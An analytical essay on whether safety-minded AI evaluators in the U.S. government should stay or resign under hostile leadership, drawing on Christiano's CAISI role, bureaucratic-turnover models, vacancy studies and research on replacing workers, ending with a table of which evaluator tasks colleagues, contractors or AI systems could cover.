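Paul Christiano is the best-known example of a safety expert who stayed. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, or how to make AI systems do what people intend, and he later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. In 2024 he became Head of AI Safety at the U.S. AI Safety Institute, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models.

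Christiano kept a role at the centre after Trump returned to office, through the first renaming and the long gap without a director. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, his work at the centre included evaluating advanced models, including their abilities relevant to national security, and finding ways to reduce the risks. His case is evidence that a government uninterested in AI safety may not quickly force out everyone who cares about it.

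Christiano and Burns fared differently, although both had worked on AI safety at a leading company. This may be because Christiano was a technical official already in place, while Burns would have been the centre's public face. It may instead be because Burns came from Anthropic, which the administration was fighting, while Christiano had left OpenAI years before. Two people are too few to separate these explanations, but either would give an evaluator already in post better odds than a newcomer.

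It is much harder to tell what Christiano achieved by staying. The Foundation lists the subjects he worked on but no specific results, and it has an interest in presenting a new board member well. The centre's evaluations of DeepSeek came out while he was there, but colleagues might have produced them without him. To estimate how much difference his staying made, one would need to know which tests he designed, which decisions they changed, and whether anyone else at the centre could have done the same.

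In September 2026, Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at OpenAI, while keeping his government job. The Foundation describes him as a current senior technical adviser at the centre, while Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* puts that role in the past tense. The Foundation is the better source here because it states, in a footnote to its announcement, that he will handle the conflict of interest by recusing himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

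The second recusal covers tests of all companies' models. If Christiano had withdrawn only from tests of OpenAI's models, an adviser with a seat on OpenAI's board would have been judging its competitors. His original job was to run model tests, but he now holds a government post in which he takes no part in them. A staff list would show no vacancy, but the effect on evaluations is the same as if he had resigned.

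An evaluator who stays but gives up the evaluations could even leave the centre slightly worse off than one who resigns. After a resignation, the manager can point to the vacancy and ask for a replacement. If the evaluator stays, there may be no vacancy to fill, and leaders who dislike spending money on the centre can say that it already has a senior expert. It is unclear whether this has happened at the centre. Christiano can still advise on matters outside his recusals, which could include general guidance on security or on responding to incidents, and he may do more good on OpenAI's board than he could have done as a full-time official. But that good comes from the board role, which he could have had even if he had resigned from the centre.

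Christiano's position also differs from that of an official whose leaders have taken away their useful work. He lost his work on the evaluations because of a role he chose to take on, and the administration did not order him to stop. The two situations look alike from outside because in both, a respected person stays on the staff list while the tests are left to someone else or not done at all.

### Departures among staff and White House advisers

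ABC News reports that the centre has also lost staff. These departures may affect its work more than the changes of director, because a small office may have only one or two people who know how to run a particular test. The effect depends on how many of those who left were evaluators and whether anyone took over their tests, which outsiders have little way of finding out.

The White House has lost AI advisers too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June 2026 that David Sacks, one of the two main architects of the administration's AI policy, had left earlier in the year to join the president's council of science advisers. The other, Sriram Krishnan, planned to leave by the end of the month. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also leaving, which Axios said would further reduce the administration's technical expertise.

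No direct successor to Sacks or Krishnan had emerged at that point, but Ryan Baasch, a National Economic Council aide who had worked alongside them, was carrying on their agenda. Much of their influence went to people with larger jobs elsewhere, including Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Bessent and Cairncross then clashed over how to respond to Anthropic's models. Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough.

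In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that he would lead a new Super Intelligence Force, which would consult consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others. Like Raman, Clayton took this on alongside a demanding full-time job. The administration seems to find it easier to add AI to a senior official's duties than to appoint someone to work only on AI.

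These advisers are a weak comparison for a safety-minded evaluator. They were political appointees who largely agreed with the president, and Sacks kept his influence after giving up his post. In July, Straight Arrow News still described him as an outside White House adviser, and he was publicly arguing against restrictions on Chinese AI models. An evaluator who resigns because the leaders oppose safety work is unlikely to keep such access.

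## Who is chosen as the successor

When an agency refills an evaluator's post, the successor depends on who is willing to apply and whom the leaders will accept. An administration hostile to AI safety work narrows both groups, and it tends to exclude the same people from each. The experts who care most about safety have the most reason not to apply, and they are also the applicants such leaders are most likely to reject.

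Suppose ten qualified evaluators would apply to work under friendly leaders, who would accept any of them. Under hostile leaders only four apply, and the leaders rule out two of those because of where they used to work. If ability affects neither who applies nor who is ruled out, the best of n candidates will on average be better than n/(n + 1) of the qualified people in the field, which is about 91% for ten candidates and 67% for two. The office would still get someone competent. The real drop is probably larger, since the best evaluators usually have the best offers elsewhere.

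### Who is willing to apply

Candidates for government AI posts already have reasons to hesitate. AI companies can pay much more, the application includes a question about how candidates would advance the president's priorities, and new employees can easily lose their jobs in the first year or two. A publicised removal makes that last risk much more vivid.

Suppose a researcher at an AI company rates two years in government as 10 points better than staying at the company, but rates losing the government job within weeks as 20 points worse than staying. They should apply only if the chance of early removal is below one in three. Someone who put that chance at 10% in March 2026 may have put it far higher a month later, when Collin Burns lost the CAISI director's job after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. A quiet rejection would not have had this effect, because other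 candidates would never have heard about it.

The deterrent is strongest for people who resemble the person removed. An academic with no ties to AI companies had less to fear from the Burns case than a researcher at Anthropic did, and may have expected less competition. But the leading companies employ many of the people who know how to test advanced models, so deterring them would hurt the centre's recruitment. It is unclear how many candidates were deterred. The long search for a permanent director could be due to a shortage of applicants, but slow decision-making would explain it equally well.

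### Why experts leave when they lose influence

Pay and job security do not explain why officials become experts. *Slackers and Zealots* (Gailmard and Patty, 2007) presents a mathematical model of that choice with two kinds of official. "Zealots" care about what the government does, while "slackers" care only about their pay.

The model runs over two periods. First, the legislature decides how much discretion to give an official. If it sets discretion at 5, the official may choose any policy between −5 and 5, where 0 is the legislature's preference. The official then decides whether to put in the effort to become an expert. The result of a policy depends partly on events that only an expert can foresee and correct for, much as an experienced evaluator knows which test results are misleading. At the end of the first period, the official either tries to stay or leaves for a better-paid job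 and is replaced by a newcomer.

Slackers never become experts, because expertise brings them no extra pay, and they all leave for the better-paid job. Zealots may find expertise worthwhile because the legislature gives experts more freedom in the second period. Experts will use some of that freedom to pull policy towards their own views, but the legislature accepts this because it also gets better-informed decisions. It gives no freedom to officials it knows are not experts, since they know no more than it does.

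An expert zealot stays if

g + E > w + qS + (1 − q)N

Here g is government pay and w is pay outside. E, S and N are how good policy will be in the expert's view: E if the expert stays, S under a successor who also cares and becomes an expert, and N under a successor who does not. The chance of getting the first kind of successor is q. The right-hand side includes policy because the expert still cares about it after leaving.

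Suppose E is 10, S is 8, N is 4 and the outside job pays 3 more. If q is 50%, leaving is worth 3 + 6 = 9, less than the 10 from staying, so the expert stays. If q is 80%, leaving is worth 3 + 7.2 = 10.2, so the expert leaves. This is a form of the replaceability argument, since experts can feel easier about leaving when their successor is likely to care as much as they do. Gailmard and Patty describe expert administration as a public good among zealots, each of whom would rather leave it to someone else.

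Now suppose the leaders take away all discretion. An expert who has to follow orders to the letter does exactly what a novice would do, so E, S and N become equal and only the difference in pay remains. The expert leaves. Zealots who see this coming never become experts, and the office ends up in what the model calls a "regime of clerkship", in which nobody learns the job well or stays long. This happens if any one of several conditions is extreme enough:

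- Officials are very likely to lose their jobs.
- Their aims are very far from those of the people who set their discretion.
- Outside pay is much higher.
- Expertise is very costly to acquire.
- Nearly all officials are zealots, so each can rely on the next.

The first three fit a government AI evaluator under hostile leaders fairly well. The model therefore predicts that if leaders stop evaluators from choosing tests or reporting results, the evaluators who have put the most into the job will have the most reason to resign, and their successors will have little reason to learn the job.

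The model differs from the evaluator's position in three important ways, though. First, much of an evaluator's skill is also useful to AI companies, whereas expertise in the model is valuable mainly inside the agency, like knowledge of its records and procedures. People will learn to test AI models whatever the government does, so qualified successors will exist, but they can also leave easily. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) likewise conclude that the pay and promotion rules that keep committed officials differ a lot between agencies where expertise is valuable to private employers and those where it has little such value. The clerkship problem applies best to what an evaluator can learn only in government, such as how to combine test results with classified intelligence about weapons.

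In the model, the legislature sets the official's discretion. In practice an evaluator's superiors can reduce it within a day, without asking Congress.

The most important difference is that the newcomer in the model is drawn at random from the people who might want the job. A hostile leader may instead choose someone who wants the opposite of what the expert wants. Gailmard and Patty note that this would strengthen the expert's reason to stay. In the example, suppose the successor would suppress dangerous findings, an outcome the expert values at −5. Leaving is then worth 3 − 5 = −2, so the expert should stay even if their own influence has fallen from 10 to 0.

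Losing influence is therefore a reason for the expert to leave, while fear of the successor is a reason to stay. Which matters more depends largely on what the leaders want from the post. If they want nothing from it, the successor will be as powerless as the expert, and the expert loses little by leaving. If they want to use it for something else, they will give a successor they trust the freedom they denied the expert, and the expert can keep that person out by staying.

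### When leaders prefer an empty post

Leaders can also leave the post empty. *Control without Confirmation* (Kinane 2019) models the president's choice when a Senate-confirmed post falls vacant. The president first decides whether to leave it empty or fill it with an acting official, and then whether to nominate someone permanent. The Senate accepts or rejects any nominee.

Kinane assumes that an empty post mostly produces inaction. For posts with real power over policy, the model therefore predicts that a president who wants to shrink an agency will leave the post empty, since inaction serves that goal and a nomination takes effort. A president who wants to expand the agency needs somebody in the post and is predicted to use an acting official, who can start at once without the Senate's approval. In posts with little power, the model predicts acting officials either way.

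To test this, Kinane collected yearly data from 1977 to 2015 on who held each Senate-confirmed post in the 15 executive departments, excluding ambassadors, US attorneys and marshals. Across the 10,331 observations, a confirmed official held the post 80.4% of the time, an acting official held it 10.4% of the time, and it was empty 9.2% of the time. Kinane inferred that the president wanted to shrink an agency if he requested less money for it than its average over the previous two years, and that he wanted to expand it if the request rose faster than inflation.

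| Powerful posts | President wants to shrink the agency | President wants to expand the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an empty post, 1977–2015 | 7.3% | 6.3% |
| Chance of an acting official, 1977–2015 | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| Chance of an empty post, 1977–1997 | 13.9% | 9.6% |
| Chance of an empty post, 1998–2015 | 3.6% | 5.0% |

The prediction about acting officials gets modest support, since the gap of one percentage point is significant only at the 10% level. The prediction about empty posts is not supported for the period as a whole, because the gap is small enough that it could easily be chance. Before 1998 the data fit this prediction well, but afterwards the pattern reversed. The published version of *Control without Confirmation* (Kinane 2021) extends the data to 2016 and emphasizes acting officials.

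The change probably came from the Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, which let acting officials serve much longer. Ramanathan explains in *How Presidents Use Vacancies and Temporary Appointments to Achieve Policy Priorities*, a summary of the published article, that presidents then became more likely to use acting officials even to shrink an agency, because doing so had fewer drawbacks for them. President Trump said in 2019 that he liked acting officials because they let him move quickly. Some of the posts that Kinane counted as empty may have had someone doing the work without the acting title.

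Before 1998, presidents seem to have left posts empty to weaken programmes they opposed, but they can now do this by putting an acting official who shares their aims in charge. CAISI's posts are closer to the later pattern because the Act's time limits do not apply to them, so leaders who want less testing can keep a trusted person in charge for as long as they like.

The prediction for an evaluator's post also depends on what the evaluator does. Kinane classed posts limited to research or data collection as having little power over policy. Leaders may not care much who runs the tests if no one acts on the results. If the results can trigger export controls or delay a model's release, leaders who don't want such interference have reason to leave the post empty, while those who want to use the results have reason to fill it quickly.

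### What the personnel records show

In both models, politics affects who stays and who gets the job. Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016), in *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government*, tested the first assumption on the records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. They left out political appointees, the military departments and people in classified or sensitive jobs. They compared departures in the first year of a new presidency with those in other years, allowing for age, education, occupation, agency and local unemployment.

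The Senior Executive Service consists of about 7,000 top career managers. Their departure rate rose from 7.7% in an ordinary year to 9.3% in a president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. In a president's first year, supervisors were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to leave, and the workforce as a whole was slightly less likely to leave.

Staff in the next grades down, GS-13 to GS-15, the top three on the ordinary pay scale, were also less likely to leave than usual. The size of the fall is uncertain, because it is 0.4 percentage points in the paper's text but 0.1 in its table of results. The fall was larger in the top grade, at 1.1 points. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these staff stay because they hope to be promoted to the jobs that senior managers have just left. In support of this, they found that 38% of the senior managers had once worked in grades 13 to 15. This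 is plausible, though nobody asked these employees why they stayed.

The most likely successor to a senior evaluator may be a colleague on the same team. That colleague already knows the tests and is willing to work there, so the agency would lose much less than if it hired from outside. However, someone waiting for a promotion also has a reason not to annoy the leaders who will decide on it.

Senior managers were also more likely to leave when their agency and the president were politically mismatched. Bolton and colleagues used experts' ratings of agencies as liberal, moderate or conservative, and counted liberal agencies under Republican presidents and conservative agencies under Democrats as mismatched. In these agencies, a senior manager's chance of leaving was 0.5 percentage points higher in any given year and 1.7 points higher in a president's third year. The chance of leaving within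 three years was 19.75% for a senior manager in a high-priority agency with no mismatch and no new president. It was 25.85% with a new president, a mismatch and a low-priority agency, so about three in four still stayed.

The mismatch effect faded after the third year and reversed in some years of a second term, when senior managers in mismatched agencies left less often than others. Bolton and colleagues suggest that appointees may have come to trust the career staff, or that successors who got on better with the administration may have replaced the people who left. In the second case, the leaders' preferences would have slowly changed who held the senior posts. Departure records alone are not enough to tell which happened.

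In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) looked more directly at whom leaders accept. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration data and found a party affiliation for almost two million employees, about two-thirds of the total. As expected, political appointees were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Among career civil servants, the difference was negligible, at about 0.2 points in the opposite direction.

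So until 2019, leaders either did not try to fill career posts with their own supporters or could not do it on a detectable scale. This is reassuring for an evaluator who fears a partisan successor, but less so than it would have been in 2019, because the politically led hiring committees and the essay question both date from 2025. Party is also a crude guide to views on AI safety. A Republican senator, Ted Budd, pressed the administration to let CAISI publish its findings, and a Democrat who thinks the risks are exaggerated could pass as a neutral choice.

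Surveys of civil servants suggest more political sorting than the voter records do. Limbocker and Richardson (2016) found that civil servants who disagreed with their agency's political appointees had lower pay and were less likely to hold influential positions. Spenkuch and colleagues found no effect of party on civil servants' careers. Both findings could be right, because leaders can keep someone out of important decisions over their views on a particular policy without knowing or caring how they vote. An evaluator's successor could then have the same grade and title but much less influence.

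Politics also affects what officials learn in post. Richardson surveyed federal executives for a study in the *Journal of Politics* and found that those who disagreed with the appointees were more likely to see their agency as politicised. Those who saw it that way were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. This is close to what Gailmard and Patty's model predicts. The survey doesn't show that politicisation caused the rest, since a disgruntled official might be quicker both to call an agency politicised and to quit. In *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, Bertelli and Lewis (2013) used a survey from 2007 and 2008 and also found a link between how much influence executives thought they had and whether they intended to leave.

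These findings also apply to the successor. A new evaluator who expects to be ignored or dismissed will probably put less effort into learning the job, so the gap in skill may not close over time as it would in a healthy office.

### Two health agencies in 2025

In 2025, two American health agencies lost senior scientists who disagreed with Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., mainly over vaccines. The government replaced them in very different ways.

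Peter Marks, who ran the part of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that regulates vaccines, resigned on 28 March 2025 after officials told him to resign or be dismissed. The FDA named Vinay Prasad as his successor on 6 May. Prasad was a cancer doctor and a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, who had strongly criticised the agency's decisions on Covid-19 vaccines. Prasad left at the end of July after a dispute over a gene therapy but returned within two weeks.

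The White House dismissed Susan Monarez, director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), on 27 August 2025, less than a month after the Senate confirmed her. Several senior scientists resigned in response, including Debra Houry, the chief medical officer, and Demetre Daskalakis, who led the centre for immunisation and respiratory diseases. The administration almost immediately made Jim O'Neill acting director. O'Neill, a former technology investor with no medical training, also stayed on as deputy to the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.

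The leaders filled both top posts much faster than the average federal job is filled. They chose someone with strong academic credentials and different priorities for the FDA, and O'Neill, a trusted manager who already worked for them, for the CDC. O'Neill's appointment settled who would run the agency, but it did not replace Houry and Daskalakis's knowledge of disease. By leaving together, the scientists drew far more attention to the dispute than one resignation would have, but they also gave the leaders several senior posts to fill at once.

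The FDA case is probably the better guide to what a hostile government could do with a senior AI post. Plenty of skilled AI researchers think the risks are overstated, so leaders who wanted a respected expert with other priorities could probably find one. Outsiders might take such an appointment as proof that the work was being handled well.

But the FDA cannot easily leave Marks's old post empty, because companies need its decisions before they can sell a vaccine. AI companies do not need CAISI's approval to release a model, so fewer people would complain if a post there stayed empty. All of these health officials were also far more senior than a typical evaluator, and the choice of an evaluator's successor is more likely to depend on the hiring committee and on who applies.

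### A successor whom the leaders trust

A successor who is closer to the leaders can be an improvement, because an expert whom the leaders distrust may achieve very little. Suppose an evaluator finds ten serious flaws a year in AI models, but the leaders act on only one of them. A less skilled successor finds six, but the leaders trust this person and act on three.

Political scientists have long argued that leaders give officials less authority the more their aims differ, and Bolton and colleagues cite evidence for this "ally principle". So a successor the administration trusts may get more staff, more access to unreleased models and a hearing at the White House. Officials also seem to work better under leaders they agree with. Spenkuch and colleagues studied 1.08 million federal contracts overseen by 15,187 procurement officers, and compared each officer's results when their own party held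 the White House with their results when it did not. Cost overruns were higher under the other party, by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun. The effect came mainly from large, complex contracts, where the officer's effort matters most.

An evaluator's work is also complex and hard to supervise, so it might suffer similarly. But a 6% penalty is small, and would justify replacing an expert with a loyal successor only if the two were nearly equal in skill. The procurement officers also did the same kind of work under every president, so the study does not measure what happens when leaders shut an expert out altogether. The case for a trusted successor depends much more on influence than on morale.

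Leaders can also want both loyalty and skill. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Personnel Is Policy* gives the example of the Steamboat Inspection Service, a federal safety agency of the patronage era. Politicians were giving thousands of Post Office jobs to supporters, but they assumed that an expert should run the steamboat inspectors, and a man named Uhler got that job without any politician's help. The think tank concludes that political influence need not displace expertise. One old example cannot show how often this happens, but it suggests that leaders are more willing to appoint an expert when they accept that the work needs doing.

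The argument is therefore strongest when the leaders object to the expert rather than the work. They may dislike the expert's former employer, an old public statement or a link to the previous government, but still want to know whether a new model can break into a power grid. In that case, the expert's departure could remove an obstacle. If they object to the work, a trusted successor will have more influence but will use it for something else. *Strategy and Consequences of the "Broken" Appointments Process*, a dissertation on federal vacancies, found that agencies without Senate-confirmed leaders responded less to a new administration. An office without a trusted chief may get fewer resources, but it may also be able to continue its existing work more easily.

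Trust can also depend on what the successor reports. Moynihan, in *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, warns that politicisation discourages officials from passing on facts that leaders do not want to hear. A successor may gain access by being agreeable, then lose it the first time they report that a favoured company's model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the successor finds six flaws, but any report that reaches the leaders might mention only two.

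CAISI's experience under Chris Fall gives some support to both sides. The administration's confidence in a director it had chosen may have helped the centre expand its testing, but it was not enough to keep the results public.

An evaluator deciding whether to resign so that someone else can take the job can check how the leaders have responded to colleagues' requests. If they have approved a test or a new hire for a trusted colleague after refusing the evaluator the same thing, the evaluator may be the problem, and a successor could well do better. If they have refused everyone, they would probably refuse a successor too.

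## How much an office's work suffers when an expert leaves

When an evaluator leaves, colleagues usually take over the urgent work, so little may seem to change at first. The damage can appear months later, as a dangerous ability that nobody thought to test for or a result that someone misread. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in an AI evaluation office. The nearest evidence comes from agencies without permanent leaders, small firms where a worker has died, and the colleagues of eminent scientists who died suddenly.

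### Agencies without a permanent leader

The Drug Enforcement Administration, which employs over 7,000 people, had no Senate-confirmed head from 2015 until June 2021. In *Do Vacancies Hurt Federal Agency Performance?*, Piper and Lewis (2022) compared agencies without confirmed leaders to agencies with them. They counted a post as vacant even if an acting official was doing the job, so their results are mostly about agencies with temporary leaders.

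In a 2020 survey, federal executives rated how well their own agency carried out its mission, on a scale from 1 to 5. Piper and Lewis averaged the ratings for each of 77 agencies. They also counted the months each agency had spent without a confirmed head since President Trump's first inauguration, roughly 42 months earlier. The average was 17 months.

Agencies with longer vacancies had lower ratings. Before any adjustments, an agency without a confirmed head for all 42 months scored 0.25 points lower than an agency that had one throughout, though this gap could be chance. The gap grew to 0.46 points when Piper and Lewis adjusted for the type of agency, the president's priorities and the number of leadership changes. It was about 0.42 points when they dropped the president's priorities and added the agency's size, its staff's skill before Trump took office, and respondents' politics.

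The standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of how widely they spread around the average, was 0.49. A vacancy lasting the whole period was therefore associated with a drop of between half a standard deviation and almost one. The paper's summary puts the drop at about one standard deviation, the top of that range.

Executives may overrate their own agencies, so Richardson, Piper and Lewis, in *Measuring the Impact of Appointee Vacancies on US Federal Agency Performance*, used executives' ratings of other agencies from the same survey, mainly those they worked with most. From 4,555 ratings they scored 142 agencies, correcting for raters who were unusually harsh or generous. Their comparison controlled for the president's priorities, changes of leader, and each agency's structure, political reputation and staff skills.

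The two sets of results are similar when both are in standard deviations:

| Time without a confirmed leader | Drop in executives' ratings of their own agency | Drop in ratings by outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.14 to 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| 24 months | 0.29 to 0.53 | 0.36 to 0.44 |
| 42 months | 0.51 to 0.94 | About 0.64 |

An average agency that fell by 0.64 standard deviations would end up below roughly three-quarters of the others.

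The table is based on the assumption that each month of vacancy does equal harm. When Richardson and colleagues dropped this assumption, they found that most of the harm came early. Their coefficients imply a fall of roughly 0.29 points in the first year, 0.18 in the second and 0.06 in the third, on a scale where agencies scored between about −2 and 1.4. This may be because staff and outside partners start to treat an acting head who has stayed for years as the real one.

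These ratings are opinions, and only 9% of the executives invited to take the survey completed it. But party loyalty does not seem to explain the result. Republicans rated agencies slightly higher than Democrats did, as one would expect under Trump. Yet the effect of vacancies became a little larger when Richardson and colleagues removed the agencies on which the parties clearly disagreed.

It is harder to tell whether the vacancies caused the poor ratings. A troubled agency may struggle to attract a leader, and a president who dislikes an agency may leave its top post open while cutting its budget and ignoring its advice. Piper and Lewis found no significant link between the skill of an agency's staff before 2017 and the length of its later vacancies. The effect of vacancies on ratings was also similar among agencies with a political reputation opposed to the president's.

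They then calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to undermine their result. A hidden cause that explained about 5% of the remaining variation in both vacancy length and performance would make the result statistically insignificant, and one that explained about 26% would remove it entirely. Leaders' hostility could plausibly reach the low 5% threshold, which is a particular problem when applying the results to an office whose leaders dislike its work.

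### Why temporary leaders achieve less

In early 2021, Kathleen McGettigan, a career official, served as acting director of the Office of Personnel Management for about five months until the Senate confirmed a director. The office still processed retirement claims by hand in an abandoned limestone mine in Pennsylvania. Automating the work would take years and need the cooperation of hundreds of agencies. As Richardson and colleagues point out, an acting director could not expect to finish such a project. Her staff would have hesitated to put effort into something the next director might drop, and Congress would have been slow to fund it.

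The example includes two of the three proposed reasons why vacancies do harm: temporary leaders plan for the short term, and outside partners invest less in the agency. The third is lower morale, because staff can take a long vacancy as a sign that the president and Congress do not care much about their work.

Piper and Lewis checked these explanations against other survey questions, which executives answered on a scale from 0 to 4. A year without a confirmed leader was associated with a drop of 0.11 in agreement that the agency was investing in its future and 0.12 in satisfaction with the agency. The largest drop, 0.20, was in ratings of political appointees' effort to make sure the agency had what it needed. The drop in ratings of congressional committees' effort was about half as large. Staff's sense of urgency showed no clear effect, so people in these agencies may work as hard as before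 but on shorter projects and with less help.

The number of leaders mattered much less than the time without a permanent one. Piper and Lewis found no clear effect of turnover, and the outsiders rated agencies with more changes of leader slightly higher. If the same is true of CAISI, its 14 months without a named director may have done more harm than losing two directors in quick succession. The comparison is loose, because CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation and the centre is far smaller than most of these agencies. But an acting director who also runs NIST has much the same reasons to avoid projects that take years.

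### Offices that coped well

Inspectors general, who audit federal agencies and investigate fraud, resemble AI evaluators more than most agency heads do, because they check other people's work and report what they find. In *Inspectors General* (2018), GAO, Congress's auditor, surveyed nine acting inspectors general whose offices had lacked a permanent head for over a year, and a sample of employees from such offices.

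At least eight of the nine said that having an acting head had no effect on how the office planned and carried out its work. Between 49% and 69% of employees agreed, depending on the question, while 8% to 24% saw a negative effect. Employees were more negative about morale, which 36% thought had suffered and 10% thought had improved.

The response rates were at least 71%, so the answers are much less likely than those in the executive survey to come from an unusual minority. However, the acting heads were judging themselves. According to Government Executive's *Acting Inspectors General Can Get More Done Than You Might Think*, two of them were reluctant to make changes that a permanent successor could not easily reverse. This fits the idea that routine work continues under a temporary leader but long-term work suffers.

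Inspectors general also have legal protections that AI evaluators lack. The law lets them hire their own staff and see their agency's records directly, and requires the agency head to send their regular reports to Congress unaltered. An inspector general's office can therefore do a lot without a powerful leader to defend it. CAISI has no such protections, and officials above it were able to halt its published evaluations.

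O'Connell reviewed the research and found other reasons to doubt that vacancies always do harm. An acting leader from the career staff may know more than a political appointee, and a longer search may produce a better permanent leader. In a study of 42 agencies, senior employees were sometimes slightly more satisfied while the top post was vacant, perhaps because they had more responsibility.

But O'Connell also cites a review of 41 government failures between 2001 and 2014. Vacancies and delayed appointments played a part in eight of them. Such delays slowed work on the plan for who would do what in a catastrophic hurricane, which left officials unprepared for Hurricane Katrina. Similarly, an evaluation office under an acting director might test every new model on time but have no plan for what to do if a test reveals something very dangerous.

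Miller and Piper's survey experiments measured public opinion of presidents and agencies, so they do not help to settle how much an office's work suffers when an expert leaves. An agency could perform badly without voters noticing who was in charge.

### When a firm loses one worker

Most officials who resign are not heads of agencies, and the skill of ordinary staff matters too. Piper and Lewis estimate that an agency whose staff were one standard deviation more skilled scored about 0.20 points higher, roughly as much as an agency lost during 20 months without a confirmed leader. But that estimate covers the combined skill of hundreds or thousands of people. To measure one person's contribution, researchers need departures unrelated to how well the workplace was doing, and unexpected deaths are among the few.

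*How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024) studies about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly, comparing each with a similar firm where nobody had died. It excludes deaths of workers who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years. The firms had fewer than 30 employees, about the size of a small evaluation office.

On average, firms had 0.34 fewer workers than the comparison firms in the first year after the death and 0.12 fewer in the second. After that, the difference was too small to detect. These firms wanted to replace the worker and could hire whomever they liked. An evaluation office would probably take longer if its hires need approval from leaders who may prefer to keep the post empty.

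The other workers became more valuable to the firm. Their pay rose by about 0.7% in the first year, and they were slightly more likely to stay. If the firm could easily have hired an equally good replacement, it would have had no reason to pay the existing staff more. Over five years, their combined extra pay came to about €4,200, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings.

Jäger and colleagues used these changes to estimate that replacing a worker costs a firm between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. For an evaluator on $180,000, that would be between $117,000 and $500,000. Surveys of employers usually find hiring and training costs of about one month's pay. Their estimate is higher than the surveys' and includes losses that employers may not think of as hiring costs, such as the worker's knowledge of the firm. It also depends on an economic model of how firms set pay, so it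 is less certain than the effects on staff numbers.

Several conditions seem to make a worker harder to replace:

- **Few people nearby do the same job.** Coworkers in the same occupation gained about €187 a year where their occupation was scarce locally and €122 where it was common, though this difference could be chance.
- **The firm is already hiring a lot.** Each extra hire costs more than the last, so losing three evaluators in a year would cost more than three times as much as losing one.
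- **Colleagues in other jobs depend on the person.** After the death of a manager or a highly skilled worker, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, which suggests that they had become less productive.

The last of these probably matters most in an evaluation office. If the only person who understands biological weapons leaves, the programmers who build tests on that subject may have little useful to do.

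The German records have no data on what the firms produced, so the study cannot measure the drop in output. The records also leave out civil servants. The firms raised the remaining workers' pay to keep them. An agency generally cannot do this for its remaining evaluators, so it may lose a second person soon after the first.

People also leave jobs for other reasons. At the comparison firms, about 43% of the workers matched with those who died had left their firm five years later. An evaluator who resigns this year might otherwise have left in two years for a better-paid job, in which case the office loses only two years of their work by the resignation.

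### When a field loses a leading scientist

When a specialist leaves, the main loss may be ideas. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) followed the colleagues of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active in research. On average, the eminent scientists were 57 and had written papers with 47 of the colleagues in the study. The paper matched these colleagues with similar scientists whose eminent coauthors had not died.

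After the death, the colleagues' output of papers, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. Across 47 colleagues, that loss equals the output of about two to four average colleagues, in addition to the loss of the dead scientist's own future work.

Azoulay and colleagues then found that the coauthors who lost most worked on the topics most similar to the scientist's, which suggests that they had relied on the scientist for ideas. People working with the scientist at the time lost only slightly more than earlier coauthors, and that difference could be chance. It should have been much larger if the scientist had mainly supplied a skill to a team. Coauthors of scientists with strong connections to the main funding agency did not lose more than others, though they should have if the scientists had mainly helped colleagues to get grants.

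An evaluator who often suggests new things to test may therefore be much harder to replace than one who runs tests equally well but rarely suggests new ones. But the scientists in the study were from roughly the top 5% of their profession, and most evaluators do not have that much influence on their field.

Losing a dominant expert can also help other people. Azoulay and other coauthors later studied 452 eminent scientists who died early. They found that scientists who had never worked with the deceased went on to publish 8.6% more papers in the deceased's subfields, as Inside Higher Ed reported. While a leading figure was alive, newcomers may have been reluctant to challenge them or found it hard to enter the field. A senior evaluator could hold back colleagues in the same way, for example by insisting on a method that younger ones think is outdated. But the newcomers in the study were free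 to enter the field after the death, whereas an office under a hiring freeze may have no newcomers.

Both studies examine deaths, but an evaluator who resigns can spend the last few weeks writing down how each test works, and can still answer questions afterwards. They also keep having ideas, and if they publish new tests from a university, their old colleagues can use them. So the 5% to 8% loss is probably too high an estimate for an evaluator who stays in the field and in touch with old colleagues.

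In other respects a resignation can be worse than a death. It may lead colleagues to leave too, especially if the evaluator resigned in protest. Leaders who wanted the post gone may also welcome it, whereas nobody in the German firms had a reason to welcome the worker's death.

### An AI evaluator's work, task by task

Almost anyone with technical training could take over some of an evaluator's tasks, but others depend on one person's judgement or reputation. The table gives rough judgements of who could cover each task, assuming the office is still allowed to do the work.

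| Task | Colleagues | Contractors | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing tests | If they know the subject | For well-understood dangers | Good at details, weaker at deciding what to test |
| Running tests | Yes | Yes, if they have access to the model | Most of it |
| Interpreting results | If they know the test's history | Partly | As a second opinion |
| Dealing with developers | After a few months | Rarely | Preparation only |
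| Briefing decision-makers | If the decision-makers trust them | Rarely | Drafting only |
| Objecting inside the office | If they feel secure enough | Very unlikely | No |

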